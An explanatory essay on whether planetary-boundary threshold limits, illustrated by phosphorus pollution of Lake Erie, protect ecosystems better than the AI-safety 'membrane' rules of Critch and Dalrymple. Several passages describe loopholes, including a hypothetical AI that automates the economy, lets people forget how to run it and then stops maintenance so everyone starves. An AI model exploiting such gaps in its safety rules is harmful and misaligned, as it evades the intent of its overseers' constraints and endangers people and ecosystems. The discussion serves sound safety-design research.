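# Planetary boundaries as threshold constraints, instead of membranes, for protecting the biosphere

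## Protecting a biosphere that has no clear edge

Planetary boundaries are limits that scientists have set on human pressure on the Earth, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or phosphorus washed into the sea. Johan Rockström, Will Steffen and colleagues published the first set in 2009. Separately, researchers in AI safety have proposed protecting living things by forbidding an AI to break through the skin, cell wall or other membrane that separates a living being from its surroundings. This rule suits a person or a bacterium, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a forest or a lake. Limits on totals, like the planetary ones, are an obvious candidate for protecting such ecosystems.

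### A lake and its farms

Lake Erie, the shallowest of the Great Lakes, supplies drinking water to 11 million Americans. In summer, its western end can turn green with cyanobacteria (blue-green algae), some of which make toxins. Phosphorus feeds the bacteria. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's progress report, *U.S. Action Plan for Lake Erie* (2026), nearly half the lake's phosphorus load comes from one river, the Maumee, whose watershed covers 6,571 square miles of Michigan, Indiana and Ohio. Corn and soybeans take up most of that land. Diffuse sources, chiefly fertiliser that rain carries off fields, contribute 90% of the river's phosphorus.

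Each acre loses only about 0.5 to 1.9 pounds of phosphorus a year. At those rates, a 1,000-acre farm adds roughly 240 to 860 kilograms a year to the Maumee, or 0.01% to 0.04% of the plan's annual target of 2,287 tonnes for the river. Closing that farm would make no noticeable difference to Lake Erie.

The phosphorus does its harm through algae, which multiply, die and rot. The rotting uses up the oxygen in the water, and fish suffocate. Carpenter, Caraco and colleagues (1998) point out in *Nonpoint Pollution of Surface Waters with Phosphorus and Nitrogen* that phosphorus is not directly toxic to people or animals, which is why US regulators had set no drinking-water standard for it.

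In shallow lakes the damage can also reinforce itself. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how plants on the bed keep a lake clear by holding down the mud, taking up nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that graze on algae. These processes absorb the extra phosphorus until the load grows too high. The plants then get too little light, waves and fish stir up the bare mud, and fish eat the grazers that have lost their cover. The murky state maintains itself, so Scheffer expects such lakes to change abruptly rather than gradually. The farm that sends the last kilogram of phosphorus before the change has done nothing different from its neighbours.

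*The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012) reviewed whole-lake experiments and case histories and concluded that cutting phosphorus inputs is the only proven way to control eutrophication. Full recovery can lag those cuts by 10 to 40 years because the sediment keeps releasing stored phosphorus. Schindler counted Lake Erie among the lakes that had recovered this way, but its recovery did not last. Its blooms in the 2010s were severe enough that EPA called those of 2020–2024 mild by comparison.

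One rule that might have protected the lake is a ban on breaching the boundary of any fish, plant or water flea. On any ordinary reading the farmers obeyed it, since they put fertiliser only on their own land and rain washed it into the river. A stricter reading could count each farm's fertiliser as a breach, because it fed the algae that suffocated the fish. But then every farm in the watershed is in breach for a contribution too small to matter by itself, and the rule must either forbid them all to farm or let them all continue.

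A threshold constraint keeps a total below a set value. The United States and Canada adopted one for phosphorus in Lake Erie in 2016. It allows up to 6,000 tonnes a year into the lake's central basin, and 860 tonnes from the Maumee between March and July, 40% less than in 2008. The limits are well above zero because the lake's fisheries need some phosphorus.

The rules can also conflict. Scheffer notes that people can often return a murky lake to clear water by temporarily reducing its stock of fish. A rule that protected each fish would forbid this.

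Setting a limit on a total does not ensure that it is met, as Lake Erie also shows. Ohio, Michigan and Ontario had committed to reach the 40% cut by 2025. Despite more than $400 million in incentives to farmers, the major tributaries still routinely exceed their targets, and one wet year could reverse the recent fall in loads. Carpenter and colleagues explain that diffuse pollution is hard to control because runoff varies with the weather and depends on what millions of people do every day, whereas an inspector can measure a sewage pipe at one spot. They cite a 1978 estimate that, even with the pipes shut, 72–82% of the over-fertilised lakes in the United States would still have needed cuts in diffuse phosphorus to meet water-quality standards.

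### Ecosystem, biosphere, Earth system

The word "ecosystem" came out of a dispute among ecologists of the early twentieth century, some of whom held that a forest or a prairie, with all its plants and animals, was itself a "complex organism". Tansley (1935), in *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms*, thought this went too far. He proposed to speak of systems in the physicist's sense, which include the soil and climate along with everything that lives there. He wrote that such systems "overlap, interlock and interact with one another", and that isolating one for study is partly artificial. He still considered them real, and thought the more self-contained ones were more stable. But he also noted that the larger birds and mammals of prey range far outside any plant community to which one might assign them.

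Later definitions are also loose. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ecosystem Approach* defines an ecosystem as a dynamic complex of living communities and their non-living environment "interacting as a functional unit". It sets no scale, so an ecosystem can be as small as a grain of soil or as large as the whole biosphere. Under a definition on the website of UN-REDD, the United Nations programme on deforestation, an ecosystem's spatial limits depend on why someone is defining it.

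A lake is a comparatively easy case because it has a shore, but Lake Erie's shore does little to separate it from what harms it, such as phosphorus from farms. A wider boundary around the 30,000 square miles of land that drain into the lake would include the source of the phosphorus. But the farmers would then be inside the boundary, so a rule against breaking in from outside would not restrict them.

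The biosphere presents the same difficulty at the largest scale. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, defines it as the part of the Earth system that comprises all ecosystems and living organisms, together with dead organic matter such as leaf litter. The Earth system is wider and consists of the planet's air, oceans, ice, land and life, and the flows of energy and matter that connect them. Everyone who might damage the biosphere lives inside it, even if one places its edge where the atmosphere thins out into space.

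A system with no clear edge can still be measured through its aggregate state, which is the value of one or more quantities summed or averaged over the whole. Examples are the carbon dioxide concentration of the atmosphere and the tonnes of phosphorus that enter a lake in a year. An aggregate does not depend on where the edges of organisms lie, but it omits details such as which farm lost the phosphorus.

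The choice of which quantity to limit can be contentious. Schindler argued against colleagues who wanted to limit nitrogen in lakes as well as phosphorus. He cites an estimate that controlling both in the Baltic Sea would cost €3.1 billion, against €0.21–0.43 billion for phosphorus alone. A nutrient load that was once safe may also become unsafe as other conditions change. Lough Neagh in Northern Ireland, the largest freshwater lake in the United Kingdom, has recently had its biggest blooms since the 1970s. In the BBC's *How can Lough Neagh's blue-green algae problem be solved?*, researchers attribute about 60% of the nutrient load to agriculture and about a quarter to wastewater, with the rest coming from septic tanks, industry and households. But they also point to the invasive zebra mussel, which eats the competitors of cyanobacteria but not the cyanobacteria themselves, and to water that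 has warmed by about a degree since 1995, which causes the sediment to release more phosphorus.

### What a constraint asks of an agent

Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an aim, such as a farmer, a company or an AI system. Its aim, or objective, ranks outcomes. If the objective is profit, the agent prefers more profit and gives no weight to anything that doesn't affect it. A constraint divides the agent's options into those it may take and those it may not, and no amount of profit makes a forbidden option permissible. This distinguishes a limit on phosphorus from a charge on it, because an agent that treats pollution as one cost among others will pollute whenever the return is high enough.

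Constraints can apply to actions or to states of the world. "Do not spread fertiliser before a heavy storm" restricts an action, and a farmer can tell immediately whether he has complied. "Keep the Maumee's spring load under 860 tonnes" restricts a state, and the river may exceed that limit because of the weather or neighbouring farms even if the farmer does everything right.

Rules about actions have the opposite weakness, because every farm can follow them while the number of farms or animals grows. In Ohio's part of the Maumee watershed, livestock numbers rose by an estimated 88% between 2002 and 2017. According to EPA, farmers used less commercial fertiliser as manure increased, so the effect on the lake can't be known without measuring the total nutrients reaching it.

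AI-safety researchers also like constraints because nobody knows how to write an objective that captures everything people value. An AI with such an objective would need no further rules. Without one, a short list of things the AI must never do looks more manageable. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, has put his hopes in one such rule, to defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings, which he considers "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of writing on the idea, sets out the underlying hypothesis that certain features of possible futures are simple enough for people to understand, and that keeping all of them near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. People can check a plan against a list of such features without a theory of what makes a life good.

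A rule against crossing membranes requires less moral theory, but it would probably stop an AI from curing cancer, which grows inside the body. Limits on totals also reduce the need for moral theory without removing it. For example, the 860-tonne limit for the Maumee depends on a judgement about how much toxin in the water counts as a threat to people and wildlife.

An AI system could damage an ecosystem without being hostile. Suppose a system manages fertiliser for a thousand farms and has the objective of raising their profits. If extra phosphorus costs less than the harvest it protects, the system will order more, without accounting for the lake downstream. A more capable system would be better at finding every field where extra phosphorus is profitable. Splitting the system into a thousand separate ones, each managing a single farm with a negligible share of the phosphorus load, would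 not help, because copies of the same software facing the same prices would tend to make the same choice in the same week.

Andrew Critch, who developed much of the theory of membranes for AI safety, believes that many efforts to make AI systems "minimize side effects" could be described more precisely as efforts to respect boundaries. He also expects the principles to apply "across species and scales of organization". Lake Erie is a hard case for that expectation because the harm there is entirely a side effect, and the membranes stay intact until the oxygen runs out.

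### Two meanings of "boundary"

Critch's use of "boundary" can mislead readers from environmental science. He means the approximate causal separation of one region from another. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, lists Critch's examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. Each separates an inside from an outside and reduces the influence of one on the other. Critch warns that he does not mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm", and Lakin often writes "membrane" instead to avoid confusion.

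A planetary boundary is a number, such as 350 parts per million for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. No physical barrier separates air at 349 parts per million from air at 351. The boundary encloses nothing, and a factory that emits carbon dioxide does not pass through anything. Rockström and Steffen use "boundary" in very nearly the sense that Critch's warning excludes.

From here on, "membrane" means the causal separation, and "boundary" appears only in "planetary boundary". A membrane constraint forbids an agent from influencing the inside of a protected system except through that system's own channels of perception and action, so one person may persuade another by talking. A threshold constraint requires an aggregate quantity to stay on the safe side of a stated value. "Threshold" by itself refers only to the value at which a system's response changes sharply, as when a shallow lake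 turns murky. People can set a limit even where they know of no such value, as they did for several of the planetary boundaries.

Can threshold constraints protect the ecosystems that membrane constraints miss, and what would an agent have to do, or leave undone, to obey one?

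## Membrane constraints and why they miss ecosystems

A rule against breaking through membranes has to cover more than physical piercing, because manipulating someone's mind can also ruin their life, and a computer network has an inside and an outside but no physical membrane. Andrew Critch therefore defined membranes by the routes that influence takes. David Dalrymple proposed a safety rule based on this definition, which works well for a bacterium but poorly for an ecosystem such as a lake.

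### Critch's definition

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, starts from the complete state of the world at each tick of a clock. The state at one tick fixes the probabilities for the next, so the past affects the future only through the present. He divides the state into four parts:

- the inside of the living system, which he calls its viscera (V);
- the active part of the membrane (A), which the inside mainly controls and which one can read as the system's actions;
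- the passive part of the membrane (P), which the environment mainly controls and which one can read as the system's perceptions;
- the environment (E), which is everything else.

These parts are defined by how they influence one another and need not occupy separate regions of space. The environment acts on P, P acts on the inside, the inside acts on A, and A acts on the environment. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language guide to the definition, gives the example of a light that shines into someone's eyes, which then send signals to the brain, so the light affects the brain only indirectly.

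If the inside and outside influence each other only through A and P, then A and P form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside statistically independent of the outside once their values are known. Critch calls his version "directed" because it has separate channels in and out, and "approximate" because real membranes leak. Lakin's examples of leaks are airborne viruses and the faint fields that brain activity sends out of the skull.

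Critch measures leaks by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage inwards is infiltration:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

The vertical bar means "given", and Agg stands for some way of combining the ticks, such as an average or a maximum. Imagine an observer who knows the present state of the inside and the membrane and wants to predict what the system will be and do at the next tick. Infiltration is the amount by which a look at the environment would improve that prediction. Exfiltration reverses the roles:

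Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

It is high when the inside affects the world other than through the system's actions, for instance when a machine reads a person's thoughts.

To rule out stones, the definition also requires that the inside and the membrane together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. Critch represents these decisions by a rule that predicts the next state of the inside and the next actions from V, A and P alone, and he shows that such a rule can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero. A matching rule describes the environment, and the organism survives only if the environment stays "sufficiently hospitable". Critch suggests that this could define having a niche.

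### A bacterium, poisoned and starved

*Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) uses a bacterium as its main example. Ion channels and other gates in the membrane let the cell control much of what enters and leaves. In Critch's terms, the chemistry inside the cell is V, the surrounding water is E, the receptors that respond to the water belong to P, and the pumps and whip-like flagella that the cell drives belong to A.

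Suppose that at each tick the water has a 50% chance of containing a toxin that the cell's receptors cannot detect. While the membrane keeps the toxin out, the cell's next state doesn't depend on whether the toxin is in the water, so infiltration is zero. If the membrane has a hole so large that the toxin always gets in, the next state of the inside shows whether the toxin was in the water, so infiltration is one bit per tick. With a smaller hole that admits the toxin half the time, infiltration is about 0.31 bits per tick.

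An experimenter can also kill the cell by removing the sugar from the water. The cell's own channels then bring in less sugar, and the cell runs out of energy. Infiltration stays at zero until the cell dies, when the membrane falls apart and water floods in. A measure that continued past death would record this flooding, but it would record the same for a cell that had died of anything else.

The infiltration figure also depends on which futures one considers likely, because mutual information is an average over them. A lethal event that almost never happens in those futures therefore adds almost nothing to the figure.

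### Piercing, and the question about food

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2022) describes a scheme in which a computer checks an AI's plans before anyone carries them out. People and AI tools first build a world model that people can understand. A planner then searches for policies, and a checker proves how well each one performs in the model. These proofs require a formal statement of what counts as harm.

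Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a short statement can list the features of possible futures that an AI must keep near zero to make a catastrophe unlikely ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). Each feature is zero at best and otherwise negative, and the hypothesis includes the claim that available science and technology can very probably keep them all at zero. Dalrymple was optimistic largely because of the work on membranes by Critch and by Scott Garrabrant, who developed related mathematics. He has since called the draft largely outdated and pointed readers to his later programme, Safeguarded AI.

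A footnote in the draft narrows the rule so that, for an initial period while the AI is building "planetary-scale infrastructure", only the effects of its own actions on the features would count. An AI building on that scale will move a lot of earth and water, so the choice of features on the list matters for ecosystems.

Dalrymple explained what he means by "piercing" a membrane in a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024). A membrane, he wrote, divides a simplified causal model of the world, not physical space. In this model, no influence bypasses the membrane. An action pierces the membrane if it makes the model predict worse than it would have without the action. Dalrymple measures the error against the best model that has the same parts but lets any part influence any other. With logarithmic scoring, the average difference in score between the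 best models of the two kinds equals Critch's infiltration.

He was answering a commenter who had listed awkward cases. Ordinary speech probably doesn't pierce a membrane, because it uses the listener's senses in the usual way, but a sound that causes damage does. Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces their membrane, because in the model people are expected to be able to walk to nearby streets. Withholding a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't, because an omission has no counterfactual impact.

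The commenter also asked whether destroying all of a person's food sources without touching the body would violate the person's membrane. "Almost surely not", Dalrymple replied. For this reason, he said, an AI safety agenda will have to specify, alongside the prohibitions, a few constructive goals such as providing clean water and food and maintaining "hospitable atmospheric conditions".

His definition explains the answer. A good model of a person without food correctly predicts hunger and then death, so the prediction error doesn't rise.

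Lakin made a similar point a few weeks later in a dialogue with Dalrymple, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024). To check his understanding, Lakin listed several claims. One was that protecting membranes would not be enough for safety, and that people would probably have to specify clean water, clean air and a small number of other things separately. Dalrymple's whole response was "agreed".

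Both exchanges concern things that people need, so it would be a stretch to read either as a view about ecosystems. Neither covers a marsh that nobody drinks from. Lakin's list extended the membranes worth protecting "to some degree" to plants and animals, and Dalrymple accepted that part "to first order". But this extension gives membranes to the frogs in the marsh, not to the marsh itself.

### How to destroy an ecosystem without piercing anything

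The answer about food already contains most of the argument that membrane constraints miss ecosystems:

1. A membrane constraint protects only what someone can separate from its surroundings.
2. An ecosystem exchanges matter, energy and members with its surroundings, and it does so across no stable interface.
3. Most of the harm to it arrives through media that everyone shares, such as air and water, and builds up from many small contributions.
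4. An agent can therefore destroy an ecosystem without piercing any membrane.

A bacterium exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings through gates that it builds, repairs and can close. Lake Erie has no such gates at the mouth of the Maumee. The river brings in phosphorus, oxygen enters through the surface, and birds and insects come and go. One can assign the lake an inside, an environment and a passive part of a membrane, but it is hard to name an active part, meaning some feature of its edge that the inside controls. A pond behind a beaver dam comes closer, because the beavers maintain the dam. Nearly every feature of a lakeshore seems to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Garrabrant, commenting on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, doubted the division even for ordinary organisms, because some features of their membranes will seem to have the same problem.

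Even if the lake had a membrane, the measure would miss pollution that accumulates from many small sources. If 2,500 equal farms each contribute 0.04% of the lake's phosphorus, and their runoff varies independently along a bell curve, one farm's runoff provides about 0.0003 bits of information about the total, while all 2,500 together determine it completely. Every real membrane leaks, so a workable rule has to ignore leaks below some size, and it would surely ignore each farm's contribution.

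The argument shows only that an agent can destroy an ecosystem without piercing membranes, but much destruction does pierce them. Felling a forest cuts into every tree, and some pollutants damage cells directly. In a comment on Lakin's post about the bacterium, Alex K. Chen says microplastics lodge in cell membranes and weaken them. If trees and fish count as protected, a membrane constraint restrains logging and trawling, but not drainage, warming, over-fertilising or the diversion of rivers.

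Membrane constraints leave the same gap for people when they depend on something outside themselves. A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone would starve, though the AI would have broken no membrane. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That answer doesn't cover an ecosystem such as a lake, because nobody makes promises to one.

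### Looking for membranes in data

Researchers have made progress on locating membranes, which challenges the argument's first two steps. An older worry was that a Markov blanket cannot follow anything that moves. When a grasshopper jumps, its surface moves to a different part of space, so a blanket defined over fixed places would have to be enormous. A reply to *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) was that the blanket can be any variable that statistically separates inside from outside, not only a fixed set of places.

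*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this in practice. It takes measurements of many small elements and labels each one, moment by moment, as part of an object, its membrane or the environment. Beck and Ramstead trained it on 200 simulated flames travelling along a fuse. A flame constantly replaces its material, yet the algorithm marked the burning zone as the object and its front and back as the membrane, and it tracked one flame until the flame went out. They offer this as an answer to critics who thought Markov blankets could not describe things that exchange matter with their surroundings. So an ecosystem's exchanges do not by themselves prove that it lacks a membrane, and the argument's second step has to rely on the lack of a stable interface.

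Still, detecting a membrane proves little about whether what it encloses is worth protecting. On some runs the algorithm labelled the burned stretch behind the flame as the object. Beck and Ramstead preferred the usual answer because it fitted the data better, but they acknowledge that a system has exponentially many possible partitions. They pick the one that gives the simplest description of the whole and attach no metaphysical significance to it. They also tested the algorithm on the Lorenz attractor, a mathematical system in which a point moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labelled the point as an object when it was near the left loop and as environment when it was near the right.

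An AI could probably divide Lake Erie and its watershed in a way that allows compact predictions. It would place the farms inside or outside the boundary depending on which description was simpler, and that has no obvious connection with what keeps the fish alive. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities change with the choice. The plausible boundaries of a person at least resemble one another, but those of Lake Erie range from the shoreline to 30,000 square miles of Michigan, Indiana, Ohio and beyond.

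*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, December 2025), a small experiment, simulated simple agents in a shared environment and tried to recover them from the unlabelled data. The program groups variables that carry information about each other, tests whether each group has a membrane with only a small leak, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. Agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into one. So did agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places that all respond to the same sun. Organisms in a lake share almost everything, so the program might well merge them into a single "agent" with its own membrane. But it could also merge farms that respond to the same fertiliser price and the same rain. Zarncke notes that the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

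Another option is to stop requiring a sharp edge. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns every point in space a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the local blanket separates inside from outside. An ecosystem would then have a faint membrane instead of none. That seems to describe a forest edge more accurately, but a prohibition would need a cutoff below which a membrane is too faint to count, and somebody would have to choose it.

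Finding a membrane is also different from finding an agent. DeepMind (2022) proposed that agents are systems that change their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. A fish passes this test if it leaves a spot where it no longer finds food. It is unclear how the test would apply to a lake, since someone would first have to say what the lake's actions are.

### A membrane around every organism

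An ecosystem may not need its own membrane, because it consists largely of organisms, and protecting each of them might protect the whole. This would rule out much harm, possibly including some done without contact. If surrounding a house with concrete pierces the membrane of the person inside, a dam that blocks a salmon's way upstream might pierce the salmon's membrane.

Predators are the first problem for membrane constraints, because a pike literally pierces the membrane of the perch it eats. If the AI has to prevent piercing by anyone, it must separate the two, which destroys the lake's food web. Lakin once wondered whether the theory should minimise the net number of violations, though he disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. In a lake, the surest way to minimise violations is to have very few animals. The rule is more sensible if the AI is responsible only for its own piercing,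 as in Dalrymple's footnote, but the AI would still be allowed to take away what the animals live on.

Fertiliser causes a different problem, because algae take up phosphorus through their own channels and thrive on it. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asked how a cell taking in nutrients differs from one letting in a virus, since viruses generally don't break through the membrane by force. The commenter could see no difference without referring to the cell's preferences, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

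The fish that suffocate afterwards are a better candidate. Dalrymple counts a sound as piercing if it exceeds the "operating conditions" of the membrane, and water without oxygen arguably exceeds those of a gill. He probably did not intend so broad a reading, since he listed atmospheric conditions among the separate goals. Adopting it anyway would raise the kind of question that Evan Miyazono, who runs the AI-safety organisation Atlas Computing, asked in a comment on Lakin and davidad's dialogue. He asked how much of a toxin one may feed someone before it becomes a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in his breath is acceptable. He found it hard to think of a single compelling rule, but suspected that this was due more to his own limits than to the problem. For the fish, any answer would be a minimum concentration of oxygen in the water, which is a threshold constraint.

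Critch's condition that the environment stay hospitable offers another way to protect the fish. A rule could forbid an agent to ruin any organism's niche, including its food and air. However, this would restrict the state of the environment, whether or not anything crossed a membrane. It would also require choosing between organisms, since the warm, phosphorus-rich water that kills fish is an excellent niche for cyanobacteria.

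Lakin suggested extending membranes, so that a person's membrane might include their property and therefore their food. The commenter replied that his food belonged to a farmer. The extended membranes of wild animals would all overlap, because every fish in the lake needs the same water. Another commenter foresaw that if membranes grow until they guarantee safety, everyone has to pierce everyone else's all the time, and which piercings are acceptable then depends on a theory of implied consent.

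Even a perfect rule against piercing membranes would protect only organisms that exist. An ecosystem outlives its members and depends on new ones replacing them. If silt covers the gravel where a fish spawns, the adults can live out their natural lives while no young hatch. This would not break the rule, because fish that never hatch have no membranes to pierce.

### One membrane around the biosphere

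A single membrane around all life on Earth would avoid the overlaps, but the likely sources of harm, including AI systems, would be inside it, as with a line around Lake Erie's watershed. Infiltration measures only influence from the environment, which in this case would be outer space. An AI could therefore replace every forest with data centres without causing any infiltration, while a mirror in orbit that dimmed the sun might count as a violation.

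A better version counts the AI as part of the environment, even if it runs on computers in Ohio. A modeller can do this because Dalrymple's membranes divide a causal model rather than physical space. Everything the AI does to the rest of the biosphere then comes from outside the membrane.

A membrane constraint must also specify which channels are open. A rule that lets an AI talk to people but not operate on their brains can name eyes and ears as the open channels, but the biosphere has no sense organs. If every channel into the biosphere is closed, the AI would not be allowed to run at all, because its waste heat would warm the air. If the air is an open channel, someone has to limit how much carbon dioxide the AI may release into it. The planetary boundary for carbon dioxide could supply that limit, but the membrane would add nothing to it.

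### Rules for opening a membrane

Critch also hopes for what Dalrymple calls boundary protocols, shared rules by which living systems open their membranes to one another. His example is two paramecia, single-celled organisms that sometimes exchange DNA. The exchange crosses their membranes but violates neither paramecium, because each opens its membrane by its own decision rule. Critch conjectures that standard protocols of this sort tend to emerge in colonies of living systems. He labels this speculation, though he thinks "there's a theorem here".

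Dalrymple's standard example is surgery. A patient may consent to an operation, but without protocols, an overzealous protector of membranes would stop the surgeon from cutting the skin. He told Lakin that Critch's full vision would be "strictly superior" to his current one if it worked out, but that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

For ecosystems, though, a bigger obstacle than the missing mathematics is that a protocol needs a party that can admit or refuse what enters. A paramecium can keep its membrane closed, but Lake Erie can't refuse anything the Maumee River carries into it. Requiring consent from each organism in the lake wouldn't protect it either, because the algae would accept the phosphorus and the fish would refuse the culls that can return a murky lake to clear water.

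People can act on the lake's behalf, as the United States and Canada in effect did in 2016. Their agreement, which could be called a protocol between two nations that share a lake, calls for the farms along the Maumee to keep their combined phosphorus under 860 tonnes each spring.

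## How a planetary boundary is defined and set

A planetary boundary, like the 860-tonne limit for the Maumee, combines evidence with a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. But it covers the whole Earth and usually rests on weaker evidence.

Johan Rockström, Will Steffen and colleagues introduced the method in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (2009). Steffen and colleagues published a major revision in *Planetary Boundaries* (2015), and Katherine Richardson and colleagues published another in *Earth beyond Six of Nine Planetary Boundaries* (2023). Since 2024 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) has also published an annual Planetary Health Check, which updates the readings and sometimes moves the limits.

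### From a process to a number

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a process that helps to regulate the state of the Earth, such as the climate or the cycling of phosphorus.
2. Choose a control variable, which is a measurable quantity that people affect, and a response variable, which is the feature of the Earth that changes when the control variable moves. For the climate, these could be the carbon dioxide in the air and the size of the polar ice sheets.
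3. Estimate the range of the control variable over which the risk of serious change starts to climb and then becomes high.
4. Set the planetary boundary at the safe end of that range. The other end is the high-risk line.

The zone of increasing risk lies between the two lines. Earlier papers called it the zone of uncertainty, which suggests that a threshold lies at an unknown point in the range. The newer name suggests that the danger grows steadily as the control variable moves. In *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026), Richardson compares crossing a planetary boundary to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

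Scientists can measure a control variable and, in principle, how the Earth responds to it, though the answer is often a wide range because there is only one Earth to observe. Setting a boundary within that range requires a judgement about acceptable risk, as Rockström and colleagues acknowledged in 2009. They chose the safe end of every range. A group willing to accept more risk could have chosen the middle based on the same evidence. For carbon dioxide, whose range was then 350 to 550 parts per million (ppm), the limit would have been 450 ppm, and the world would still be within it.

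The first two steps also involve judgement. A process qualifies because it helps keep the Earth in a certain state, so someone must first decide which state is desirable. The choice of control variable often depends on which data are available.

The framework's publications do not always distinguish planetary boundaries from thresholds. For example, *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) defines planetary boundaries in its list of key terms as "the thresholds that keep life on Earth within a safe operating zone".

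### A safe space for humanity

The framework is meant to protect people. Sakschewski and colleagues define the safe operating space as the range of environmental conditions in which humanity can safely live and prosper over the long term. They identify this range with the Holocene, the stable period covering roughly the last 12,000 years. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) quotes the latest Health Check, which describes that period as relatively warm, with a fairly predictable climate and with water and nutrient cycles that supported farming.

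The Holocene serves as the reference state because it is the only one in which large farming societies are known to have lasted. In the ice ages before it, the air held only about 180 to 200 ppm of carbon dioxide. Before the industrial era, the concentration had last exceeded 350 ppm about three million years ago, long before our species existed.

This argument shows that the Holocene was safe, but not that every departure from it is dangerous. For almost all of the Holocene, there were also far fewer than eight billion people to feed, and the farms that feed today's population cause much of the pressure on forests, rivers and nutrient cycles. The reply has to rest on caution. We have one planet and no tested alternative to the Holocene state, so it seems reasonable to ask for strong evidence from anyone who wants to leave it.

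Scientists use Holocene conditions in two ways when setting planetary boundaries. For carbon dioxide, they start from the Holocene level of about 280 ppm and set the boundary 70 ppm higher, where they judged that serious risk begins. For fresh water, they use the range of Holocene conditions to set the boundary itself. Before industrialization, rivers on about 9.4% of the world's land were unusually high or low at any given time. Richardson and colleagues set the boundary at the 95th percentile of the natural variation in that share, which they put at 10.2%. The Health Check has since revised the figure to 12.9%. Setting the boundary this way largely skips the third step, because a value that was rare in the Holocene is not necessarily one at which harm begins.

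A proposed tenth planetary boundary, for the world's ice, follows the same approach. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), a dashboard made with PIK's support, summarises the proposal, which Su, Rockström and colleagues published in *Science* in November 2026. They set the limits for sea ice, snow cover and land ice at the 5th percentile of the Holocene range, and the limit for permafrost temperature at the 95th. Sea ice covered 16.5 million square kilometres in 2024, below its limit of 19.8 million. Land ice, at 27.63 million gigatonnes, is still above its limit of 27.48 million, but at least 0.64 million gigatonnes of it is already bound to melt. For sea ice and snow, the Holocene range comes from a 700-year climate model run, not from observations. Su and colleagues call their limits precautionary and provisional.

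Most other species also benefit from a limit meant for people, since they too are adapted to Holocene conditions. But the framework covers them mainly because a working biosphere stores carbon, recycles water and keeps the planet habitable for us. It gives little protection to an ecosystem whose loss wouldn't affect these functions, beyond counting any resulting extinctions in the global total.

### Climate change, step by step

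Climate was an obvious process to choose because it affects nearly all the others. Steffen and colleagues (2015) called climate change and biosphere integrity the two core planetary boundaries, arguing that a large enough change in either could by itself push the Earth into a new state.

The main control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. People emit a great deal of the gas, and much of it stays there for centuries. Rockström and colleagues wanted to avoid responses such as the loss of the polar ice sheets, disrupted regional climates and weaker natural carbon sinks.

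One of the three reasons given for the limit of 350 ppm was that the climate models of the time probably underestimated long-term warming. Most predicted about 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but they left out slow feedbacks such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation. Including them raised the eventual warming to about 6°C. Because warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, a rise from 280 to 350 ppm counts as about a third of a doubling. It would bring about 1°C by the first estimate and 2°C by the second. At 450 ppm, the figures are about 2°C and 4°C.

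The geological record also supported setting the planetary boundary at 350 ppm. The planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 ppm (±100 ppm), which suggested a threshold for the large ice sheets between 350 and 550 ppm, and the boundary is at the bottom of this range. Finally, parts of the Earth already seemed to be leaving their Holocene state at the 2009 concentration of 387 ppm. Summer sea ice in the Arctic was retreating quickly, and Greenland and West Antarctica were losing ice.

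Steffen and colleagues kept the carbon dioxide limit at 350 ppm in 2015 but lowered the top of the range from 550 to 450 ppm, which is now the high-risk line. They cited damage that had appeared at just under 400 ppm, including more frequent and intense heat waves and faster melting of the ice sheets.

The carbon dioxide concentration was 423 ppm in the 2025 Health Check and is 426 ppm in 2026, about three quarters of the way through the zone of increasing risk. At 3 ppm a year, it would reach the high-risk line in about eight years. Thompson notes that it passed the planetary boundary of 350 ppm in 1987, 22 years before anyone proposed that boundary.

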